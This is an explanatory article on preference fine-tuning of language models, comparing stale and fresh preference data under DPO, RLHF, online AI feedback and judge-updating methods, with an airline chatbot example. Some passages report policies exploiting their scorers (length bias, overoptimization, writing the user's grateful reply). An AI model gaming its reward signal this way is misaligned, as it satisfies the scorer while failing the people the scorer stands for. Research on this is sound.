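# Old and Fresh Preference Data in Language Model Fine-Tuning

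## Preference data, direct preference optimization, and two ways data go out of date

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, usually first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this second stage, preference tuning, as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

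Preference comparisons take time and money to collect, so developers store them and reuse them to train later models. Alternatively, the current model can write new responses for a current judge to score, which uses computing power at every round. By the time stored comparisons are reused, the model may no longer write anything like the old responses, and the developer may no longer agree with the old verdicts. Reused pairs might then train the new model towards preferences that nobody at the company still holds. Whether they do is hard to test, mostly because old responses and old verdicts are usually stored together, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

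### One pair, from prompt to reuse

Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service assistant whether she can still get a refund on a ticket she booked yesterday, and the model writes two responses. The first is three paragraphs long, thanks her for getting in touch, apologizes twice, and reaches the fare rules near the end. The second says in two sentences that her fare can't be refunded but she can change the date for free. The airline's guidelines at the time reward long, deferential answers, so the labeller marks the first response as preferred. The labeller here is a person, but it could also be an AI judge or a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses.

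The airline then stores the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser) as a triple. The triple has no field for the date, the model that wrote the responses or the guidelines in force at the time, so a careful team stores those separately.

A year later, the airline has a newer model, and management now wants short, candid answers because customers complained about the padding. The airline still has many thousands of stored pairs, and training on them takes little compute.

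### What training does with the pair

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r^*(x,y)$ measures how good a response is by the labeller's standard, and the star marks it as the true reward, which nobody observes. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the better response about an 88% chance. Because $r^*$ does not depend on time, the formula assumes that the labeller judged all the pairs by a single standard, but the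 airline has had two.

The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes the stored pairs and fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to them, with parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The developer then tunes the language model to maximize the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

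Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in reply to $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the policy writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

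Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which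 training makes as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of stored pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, and each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implied reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The implied reward is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to write $y$, and negative if it is less likely. The loss falls as the chosen response's implied reward increases relative to the rejected one's.

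One gradient step on the airline's pair therefore pushes up the log-probability of the three-paragraph answer and pushes down that of the two-sentence answer. The size of the push depends on $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which is large when the implied rewards rank the pair contrary to its label. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, both implied rewards are zero, and the weight is one half. Once the policy ranks the pair as labelled with a gap of 2, the weight has dropped to 0.12. With the same gap in the wrong direction it is 0.88. (So if the airline mixes in new pairs that favour short answers, the old pairs push harder as the new ones take effect.)

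Direct preference optimization doesn't always make the preferred response more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so it also falls if both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Training on the old pair could therefore make the airline's model less likely to produce that exact three-paragraph answer while still moving it away from the short one.

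The age of data matters because the two formulas also differ in where the responses come from. In the KL-regularized objective, they come from the current $\pi_\theta$, while in the DPO loss they come from $\mathcal{D}$, whoever wrote them. Both approaches aim at the same optimal policy, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that reaching it with either approach would take full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. In practice, coverage and computation are limited, so the source of the responses can change the result.

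### Reuse in the original DPO recipe

Reusing old data was part of DPO from the beginning. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues described, the developer samples both responses in each pair from the reference model and then collects human labels. But they added that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets than generate and label new pairs.

The recommended reference model for direct preference optimization depends on whether the model that wrote the responses is still available. If it is, the developer should use that model. If it is unavailable or unknown, the developer should fine-tune another model on the chosen responses alone and use the result as the reference model. This brings the reference model closer to the distribution that the stored responses came from.

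"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tests DPO on preference data collected from other models. One dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from a large language model whose identity the researchers did not know. They therefore fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen responses before running DPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human preferences that another team had gathered on the outputs of a different but similarly trained model. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at its best setting. So responses from another model do not by themselves spoil a training run. The experiment did not test labels that no longer hold,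 because nobody had changed their mind about what makes a good summary.

The standard remedy addresses only unfamiliar responses, and it would probably make matters worse when the labels are outdated. If the airline applied it, the new model would first learn to imitate the responses preferred last year, which are long and deferential. DPO would then use that model as its reference and penalize departures from it.

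### Online, offline, on-policy, off-policy

Papers on the subject often use *offline* and *off-policy* interchangeably, and likewise *online* and *on-policy*. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes all four terms. *Offline* training uses a fixed dataset, while *online* training keeps collecting data as it proceeds. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current policy. *Off-policy* data are responses from any other source, including demonstrations, the outputs of a teacher model and replayed text from earlier versions of the policy.

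In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define "online" more narrowly, to mean that the current policy must write the responses and a labeller must judge them immediately. They still acknowledge that online training can technically be off-policy.

An offline dataset is nearly always off-policy. Even if the airline samples all its pairs from the model it is about to train, the first update changes that model, and every remaining pair then comes from its predecessor. Off-policy data can also be online, and this has become common. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses continuously while another updates the policy, so the updates use text that a slightly older policy wrote. The data are online because they keep arriving, but they are still off-policy. In early 2024, Guo and colleagues called such mixtures rare. *Faster,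 More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* then proposed the asynchronous design for RLHF, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes modern reinforcement learning pipelines as increasingly built this way.

Iterative DPO, which collects a new batch of pairs before each round, falls between offline and online training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that such methods are only partially online and may train on either or both kinds of response.

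None of the four terms names a loss function. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss (IPO, a squared-error relative of DPO) for both online and offline training and changed only where the responses came from.

On-policy training can also rely on old preference judgements. In ordinary RLHF, the policy generates new responses at every step, but the reward model that scores them was trained on stored pairs, so the standard for judging them is as old as that dataset. Tajwar and colleagues therefore classify the whole procedure as a form of *offline* model-based reinforcement learning.

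### Stale responses and other models' responses

Off-policy text may come from an earlier snapshot of the same model or from a different model. Guo and colleagues treat these as two independent distribution shifts. The first is present at the start of training, between the model that wrote the dataset and the policy. The second develops gradually as the policy moves away from its starting point. To check that the first shift is real, they had PaLM 2 S write summaries and computed their probability under a much smaller model, GPT-2 Large. The probabilities were clearly lower than those GPT-2 Large gave its own summaries.

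Strictly speaking, only text from an earlier snapshot of the policy is stale. He et al. define staleness as the number of updates since a response was written, so a response written by version $s$ and used for training at version $n$ has a delay of $\tau=n-s$. A batch used at version 8 can mix responses from versions 5 and 7, with delays of 3 and 1. They study reinforcement learning in which a verifier scores each answer, without preference pairs, but the definition also applies to preference data. Because the system knows which snapshot wrote a response, it can correct for staleness by weighting the update by the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under that snapshot. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), earlier work shows that stale text stays useful as long as the trainer controls these off-policy updates.

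Delay can't be measured for a response from another model, because the response was never fresh. The standard DPO loss has no ratio to correct for which model wrote a response, and nobody could have computed one for the Anthropic dialogues because the model that wrote each response was unknown.

Much of today's preference data deliberately comes from models other than the one being trained. Lambert notes that two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained with chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. A policy may give a response low probability because the response is stale and training has since changed the policy, or because a stronger model wrote it and the policy cannot yet write that well. In the second case, the unfamiliar text could be the useful part. It is therefore hard to learn much about ageing from a study that labels both kinds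 of response "off-policy".

### Old responses, old labels

A label is outdated if the current target, meaning the preferences that the developer now wants the model to satisfy, would reverse it. That is a different property from age. Last year's labeller at the airline also marked correct fare rules above invented ones, and those labels hold as well now as they did then. Nor does it depend on who wrote the responses. Crossing the two gives four cases:

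| | **Old labels** (long, deferential answers win) | **New labels** (short, candid answers win) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old responses** (last year's model) | *Plain reuse.* The refund pair goes into training as stored, with the three-paragraph answer as chosen. | *Relabelling.* A current judge rereads the same two texts and marks the two-sentence answer as chosen. |
| **New responses** (today's model) | *Fresh samples, old scorer.* Today's model writes two new answers about the refund, and last year's reward model gives the longer one the higher score. | *Fresh samples, current scorer.* Today's model writes two new answers, and a current judge marks the shorter, franker one as chosen. |

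Relabelling avoids the work of generating new text, but the judge can only choose between the stored responses. If last year's model answered the refund question with two long apologies, the judge has to prefer the less bad apology, and the pair contains no example of what the airline wants.

Fresh samples with an old scorer are easy to mistake for fresh data, because the policy trains on responses written minutes ago. In this cell, the reward model can go wrong because it is scoring responses unlike those it learned from, which Guo and colleagues describe as the most common situation in RLHF. This would be a problem even if the airline had never changed its policy. A second problem arises only when the target has changed. The more accurately the reward model has learned last year's standard, the more effectively it will steer the new model towards long, deferential answers.

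Updating the scorer can be as simple as editing a prompt. When Guo and colleagues wanted shorter answers, they added a sentence to their AI judge's instructions telling it to prefer the shorter of two responses of similar quality. A reward model would have needed retraining on new preference pairs.

Most comparisons of old with fresh data set the top-left cell against the bottom-right one, so responses and labeller change together and the result cannot be assigned to either. This is a problem even when preferences have not shifted. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked why iterative DPO tends to beat the offline version. Controlled experiments suggested that a key factor is the explicit preference model that the iterative procedure adds, so some of the improvement usually credited to fresh responses may come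 from that model. A developer with a store of old pairs needs to know which kind of ageing does harm, and how much, because new responses, new labels and a new reward model must each be paid for separately.

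## How fresh preference data are generated and scored

Methods that train on fresh preference data all repeat the same loop. They differ in how often they go round it and in which parts they leave unchanged. One round for the airline's new assistant would go like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, such as customers' questions about refunds. These often come from an old preference dataset, with the stored responses thrown away.
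2. Have the current policy write two or more responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
3. Score the responses. A reward model gives each response a number, while an AI judge usually reads two responses and picks one.
4. Form pairs. With two responses per prompt, the scorer's choice settles the pair. With more, developers commonly take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.
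5. Update the policy on the new pairs.
6. Keep the old reference model, or replace it with the policy as it now stands, which leaves the policy free to move further in later rounds.

No step in this list updates the scorer, so however many times a developer repeats the loop, they are still training the model towards the preferences encoded in the scorer at the start.

### What each method refreshes, and what it costs

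| | New responses | New labels | What usually stays fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline DPO** | None | None | The whole dataset | Training only |
| **Iterative DPO** | Before each round | Before each round | The scorer | Many samples per prompt, each of them scored |
| **Online DPO** | At every step or every few steps | At every step or every few steps | The judge and its instructions | Two samples per prompt, plus a judge to compare them |
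| **Reinforcement learning with a reward model** | At every step | A score for each response, with no pairs | The reward model | Sampling, and several models in memory at once |

Zhang attributes the heavy compute requirements of iterative DPO to repeating generation and annotation in every round. Reinforcement learning with PPO also requires more memory, because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network (which estimates expected reward) must be loaded together. Iterative DPO can sample, score and train one after another, so it suits groups with less hardware.

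The choice of scorer also affects how much work scoring takes. A reward model ranks eight responses with eight scores, whereas a judge that only compares pairs might need up to 28 comparisons. Human labelling is rarely practical at this volume, so the fresh labels in this research nearly always come from another model.

### Training in batches

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe for iterative DPO that groups without a large budget could reproduce. They couldn't afford human labels during training, so they trained a reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets and used it in place of human labelers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they had fine-tuned themselves, for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each.

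In each round, the policy generated several responses per prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at a less random 0.7. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pair. If the two were identical, the researchers dropped the pair. The paper gives the number of responses per prompt as eight in one place and 16 in another, so a round took either 160,000 or 320,000 responses to produce at most 20,000 pairs for DPO training.

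As written, the algorithm trains each round on every pair collected so far, along with any offline dataset the developer started with. By the third round, some pairs are stale, but only by a round or two. The original SFT model remains the reference model throughout, while training continues from the previous round's policy. Continuing from that policy instead of restarting from the SFT model halved the training time with no visible loss of performance.

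The AlpacaEval 2 results here show how often a judge model prefers the evaluated model's answers to a fixed competitor's, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on harder prompts, without the correction.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average length on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 | not given |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | not given |
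| Iterative DPO, own reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Iterative DPO, own reward model with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B as reward model | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

The third row is usually cited as evidence for fresh responses, since iterative DPO beats offline DPO by about nine points on the first benchmark and seven on the second. The last row is just as important. For that run, Dong and colleagues changed only the scorer, replacing their own reward model with another public one whose scores correlated more strongly with response length (0.19 on average, against 0.06). The policy then wrote longer responses, and its AlpacaEval score fell below that of the offline run. Fresh sampling didn't make up for the scorer's bias toward length, and may well have helped the policy exploit it.

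The length penalty changes what the loop trains for without any new preference labels. It replaces the reward model's score $\hat r(x,y)$ with

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response and $\lambda$ is 0.001, so a thousand extra characters cost one point of reward. An airline that now wanted brevity could do the same with last year's reward model. It could not do this for candour, because nobody can count candour in characters.

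### Online AI feedback

Online DPO shortens the round to a single training step. The main example is online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in early 2024. At each step $t$, the algorithm draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$, has a language model choose between them, and immediately updates the policy on that pair. There is no separate reward model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss, which in the notation used above is

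$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{online}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_{\theta^-}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary DPO loss. The subscript on the expectation has changed because the two responses now come from $\pi_{\theta^-}$, the policy with its current parameters, instead of a stored dataset. The minus sign means those parameters are treated as constants when the gradient is computed. Changing $\theta$ also changes which responses the policy generates, and therefore which pairs the judge evaluates, but the algorithm ignores that effect and differentiates only the expression in brackets. This keeps each update as simple as an offline one.

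The judge is given a prompt that describes a good response, followed by the two candidates, and has to output "1" or "2". The probabilities it assigns to these two tokens are the preference scores. Language models tend to favour a response because of its position, so Guo and colleagues ran the judge on every pair in both orders and averaged the scores, which doubles the number of runs.

They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model of its family, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as judge. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the two halves of Anthropic's dialogue collection, helpfulness and harmlessness. Offline training used the human preference pairs that came with each dataset. The comparison covered DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third loss that stops pushing once the gap between the two responses is wide enough. Three human raters then compared the outputs, with these results:

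| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean quality out of 5 (online, offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95, 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08, 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41, 3.57 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84, 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85, 3.23 |

Raters preferred the online models by a wide margin in every comparison. On TL;DR, the offline DPO model began to deteriorate sharply after about 3,500 steps while the online one kept improving, but the raters saw the best version of each, so overtraining alone does not explain the offline models' losses. The online models also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, so Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length. Online DPO still scored higher than the other methods within each group.

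But the comparison changes both the responses and the labeller. The offline models learned from human judgments of another model's responses, and the online models learned from PaLM 2-L's judgments of their own responses. Online training also uses new pairs at every step, while offline training reuses a fixed dataset, and that alone could cause some of the overfitting.

Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that the labeller mattered a great deal. First, Guo and colleagues replaced the judge on TL;DR with smaller models. An automatic evaluator, Gemini Pro, preferred online DPO to offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 47% with PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. So with a judge no larger than the policy, fresh responses lost to old pairs that people had labelled. That loss may not be real, because human raters scored the two methods almost equally (3.41 against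 3.46 out of 5) and Gemini Pro agrees with people on only about 70% of pairs, but the large advantage seen with PaLM 2-L had clearly disappeared. Second, on the helpfulness task, a larger policy trained with online DPO beat offline DPO by 59% to 41% with PaLM 2-XS as its judge, so how large the judge needs to be varies with the task.

The other experiment kept online DPO but replaced the judge, PaLM 2-L, with a reward model trained in advance on PaLM 2-L's preferences. Both versions used fresh responses. The version with the fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version with the live judge. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion that a fixed reward model generalizes poorly as the policy's outputs change. But the reward model may also have reproduced the judge's preferences poorly from the start, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between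 the two explanations.

The request for shorter answers mentioned earlier comes from a test of how easily a live judge can be redirected. Guo and colleagues trained three models on the helpfulness task, changing only the instructions to the judge. Under the original prompt, the judge was to choose the more helpful and honest response. Under the "helpful and short" prompt, it was to consider brevity only when the responses were otherwise close. Under the "helpful and very short" prompt, brevity was one of the criteria.

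Average response length was about 120, 90 and 40 tokens respectively. Human quality ratings fell with length, from 4.08 to 3.72 to 3.26, though even the lowest was slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. This control was also useful in early runs, when the policy learned to continue the conversation by writing the user's grateful reply. The researchers stopped this by adding a line to the judge's prompt that told it to count such responses as unhelpful.

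The length test is the closest thing in this work to the airline's situation, but each of its three models trained under one set of instructions from the start. None had to unlearn a habit of writing long answers, and the training mixture contained no old pairs that conflicted with the new instructions. The test shows that editing the prompt can set a new target, but it doesn't show how old data would affect a model already moving toward that target.

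Online AI feedback also uses many samples. Guo and colleagues report that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. If each sample is a pair, that is roughly half a million responses, and a judge far larger than the model in training evaluated every pair twice. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each evaluation by having the AI judge give scores instead of a binary choice. They report that AI scores agreed with people more often than AI choices did, and that their method outperformed online AI feedback.

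### Why a fixed reward model falls behind

Unfamiliar text and an outdated standard are the two problems with an old scorer, and they need different remedies. A remedy for unfamiliar text can leave the outdated standard unchanged.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the problem of unfamiliar text. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\phi)$ for the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$ on labelled pairs whose responses come from policy $\pi$. Ordinary RLHF collects its pairs from the SFT model, $\pi_1$, so with unlimited data it finds $\phi^\circ$, the parameters that minimize $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_1}$. After some training, however, the policy has become $\pi_i$, and what it now needs is $\phi^*$, the parameters that minimize $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}$. By definition,

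$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first step. The gap therefore remains however many pairs the developer collects from the SFT model. A reward model able to represent human preferences perfectly would escape the problem, because the same parameters would then be best everywhere. Real reward models only approximate those preferences. Once the policy has moved away from the text they were trained on, its reward can go on rising while its responses, as people judge them, stay the same or get worse. The literature calls this overoptimization.

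The obvious cure is to sample new responses and pay people to label them. Ackermann and colleagues instead give each old pair a new weight according to how likely the current policy would be to write it, and retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs. The weight is the probability of the labelled pair under the current policy, divided by its probability under the SFT model:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,\Pr(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\,\Pr(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)}=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

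A preference pair gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the SFT model to generate both responses, and less if the current policy would rarely generate them. This reweighting uses only the two models' probabilities, so it needs no new samples or labels.

The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, since doing so after each update would take far too much computation. Each time, they also replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy. A much larger reward model stood in for human labellers, both to label the training data and to judge the results. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against the dataset's reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages of correction, averaged over three runs. Single runs with other models improved by 9 to 28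 points. On a chatbot dataset, the gain was only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, the summarization win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. Raw weights vary wildly because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of small numbers. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks a ratio of a million to one to about 1.014 to one. In a single-run test on the summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the reference model replaced won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore appeared without any change to the reward model.

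The term $\Pr(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula on the assumption that today's labeller would give the same verdicts as the old one. At the airline, the labels are outdated, so this assumption is false. The numerator would need the probability under the new guidelines, which can't be computed without finding out how each pair would be labelled under them.

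The correction could even do harm if it were used there. Suppose the stored data include two short answers about a lost bag, and last year's labeller chose the one with the extra apology. Today's model writes short answers, so the correction would give this pair more weight even though the labeller's verdict is outdated. These weights, like the ratio that corrects for staleness, also can't be computed without knowing which model wrote the responses.

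### Spending labels on the scorer

If reweighting can't bring in new preferences, someone has to supply new labels, and the developer must decide how best to use them. A new label can train the policy directly, as one more DPO pair, or it can train the scorer, which then labels many more pairs without further work from annotators. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) argue for using labels to train the scorer, reasoning that a model can learn to recognize a good response from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write one.

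Discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO) starts with a policy and a reward model, each trained on the same 1,600 trusted, or "gold", labels. Most of the time it works like online DPO. The policy writes two responses, the reward model picks the better one (a "silver" label), and the policy takes a DPO step. At regular intervals, the algorithm sends some recent pairs for gold labels, choosing those with the closest reward scores because the reward model is least certain about them. The new gold labels update both the reward model and the policy. The reward model is never trained on silver labels, so its labeling errors don't enter its own training data.

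Singhal and colleagues tested this mainly on small synthetic tasks for which a program can compute the true reward. In one, Unique Nouns, the model earns a point for each different noun in a 50-token text. They used 1,000 to 4,000 gold labels during training, from which the reward model produced 16,000 to 64,000 silver ones. The offline baselines received the same number of gold labels, all on responses from the start of training.

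Before testing the full method, they compared two ways of using a single static set of 50,000 labelled pairs. The first was offline DPO. The second used the pairs to train a reward model, which then stayed fixed while it labelled fresh responses for online DPO. The second method scored higher on all four tasks, including 33.2 against 12 on Unique Nouns and 7.8 against 6.9 on Word Collector. In Word Collector, the model has to fit as many words as it can from a list of 30 into a short text. Since both methods had the same labels and the same loss, the gain came from the fresh responses together with the reward model that labelled them. A reward model trained on old data can therefore be worth using, as long as the standard it learned still holds.

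As training went on, however, the fixed reward model's rankings of pairs from the current policy matched the true reward less and less often on most tasks. At some points its accuracy was only about 50%, no better than chance. D2PO's refreshed reward model stayed well above chance and improved on some tasks, even though it was trained on far fewer gold labels.

This carried over into the policy's results on three of the four tasks. On Word Collector, D2PO needed 100 gold labels to reach a reward that online DPO, using gold labels alone, needed 300 to reach. The paper puts that reward at around 35, above the task's stated maximum of 30, so the comparison is more reliable than the figure. D2PO showed no clear advantage on the arithmetic task.

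Evidence from realistic chat is more limited. With a budget of 500 GPT-4 labels ($60 per run), D2PO raised the reward more than the alternatives did, but Singhal and colleagues found no consistent pattern on AlpacaEval. They also tried labeling the pairs with the policy's own implied reward instead of a separate scorer. This worked better than every other method on one task but failed to converge on two others, probably because the policy was training on its own noisy labels.

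In all of these experiments, the source of the gold labels applied the same standard throughout. If that standard changed, D2PO would at least expose the reward model to the new one, because each new batch of gold labels would reflect it and would cover responses the policy had just written. The experiments weren't designed to measure how quickly a few hundred new labels would override the old ones.

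### Written feedback for a judge

A preference label shows which response won but not why. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use an expert's written assessments to keep a judge current. They train a policy against a weak AI judge, pause to collect the expert's comments and scores on the policy's latest responses, update the judge with them, and resume training.

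Ye and Benton tested the method on two tasks whose outputs no program can check. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, the judge was a copy of the model being trained, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human expert. To set an upper limit, they trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. They then measured how much of that improvement over the starting model each of the other methods recovered with fewer expert assessments.

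| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Judge updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on the expert's assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the judge's prompt had worked well for response length but had limited effect here. The prompts contained either a scoring guide based on the expert's comments or a few worked examples of the expert's grading. Updating the scoring guide helped once on the stories and hardly at all after that, and on the research plans it did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. This is probably because PaLM 2-L was a capable judge and only had to be told to prefer shorter answers, whereas Qwen3-8B had to be taught what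 makes a story good. If so, an airline that wants shorter answers can probably edit a prompt, but one that wants its assistant to judge better when to bend the fare rules may have to retrain the judge.

Fine-tuning worked better, in large part because of the written comments. When the researchers trained the judge on the expert's scores alone, the policy learned to exploit it sooner, and the judge's agreement with the expert fell rapidly.

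In the prompt-based runs, most of the expert's assessments went to choosing between candidate prompts and checking, 100 responses at a time, whether the policy had started to score higher with the judge but lower with the expert. Ye and Benton checked this often because they found the damage difficult to reverse. Replacing the judge was not enough to restore a policy that had already overoptimized against the old one.

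## What theory predicts for old responses and old labels

A developer with unlimited preference data would have no reason to worry about the age of the responses, but the labels would still matter. Take one prompt, two responses A and B, and a labeller who prefers A in a share $p$ of comparisons. Write $h=\hat r_\theta(x,A)-\hat r_\theta(x,B)$ for the gap between the implied rewards. Averaged over many labels, the DPO loss on this pair is

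$$-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(h)=p$. Substituting the definition of the implied reward from Rafailov and colleagues gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The right-hand side depends on the reference model, $\beta$ and the labels. It doesn't depend on which model wrote A and B, or on how often the pair appears in the data, because ten times as many copies multiply the loss by ten but don't move its minimum. Last year's responses and today's would therefore lead to the same policy if the labels agreed.

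This result requires full support as well as unlimited data. Every response must have some chance of appearing in a comparison, because labels can't determine the probability of a response that is never compared. The policy must also be able to match all the label rates at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the underlying equivalence between rewards and policies for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate probability for every response to every prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses, so it may have to fit some pairs worse to fit others better, and the more frequent pairs then have more weight in the fit.

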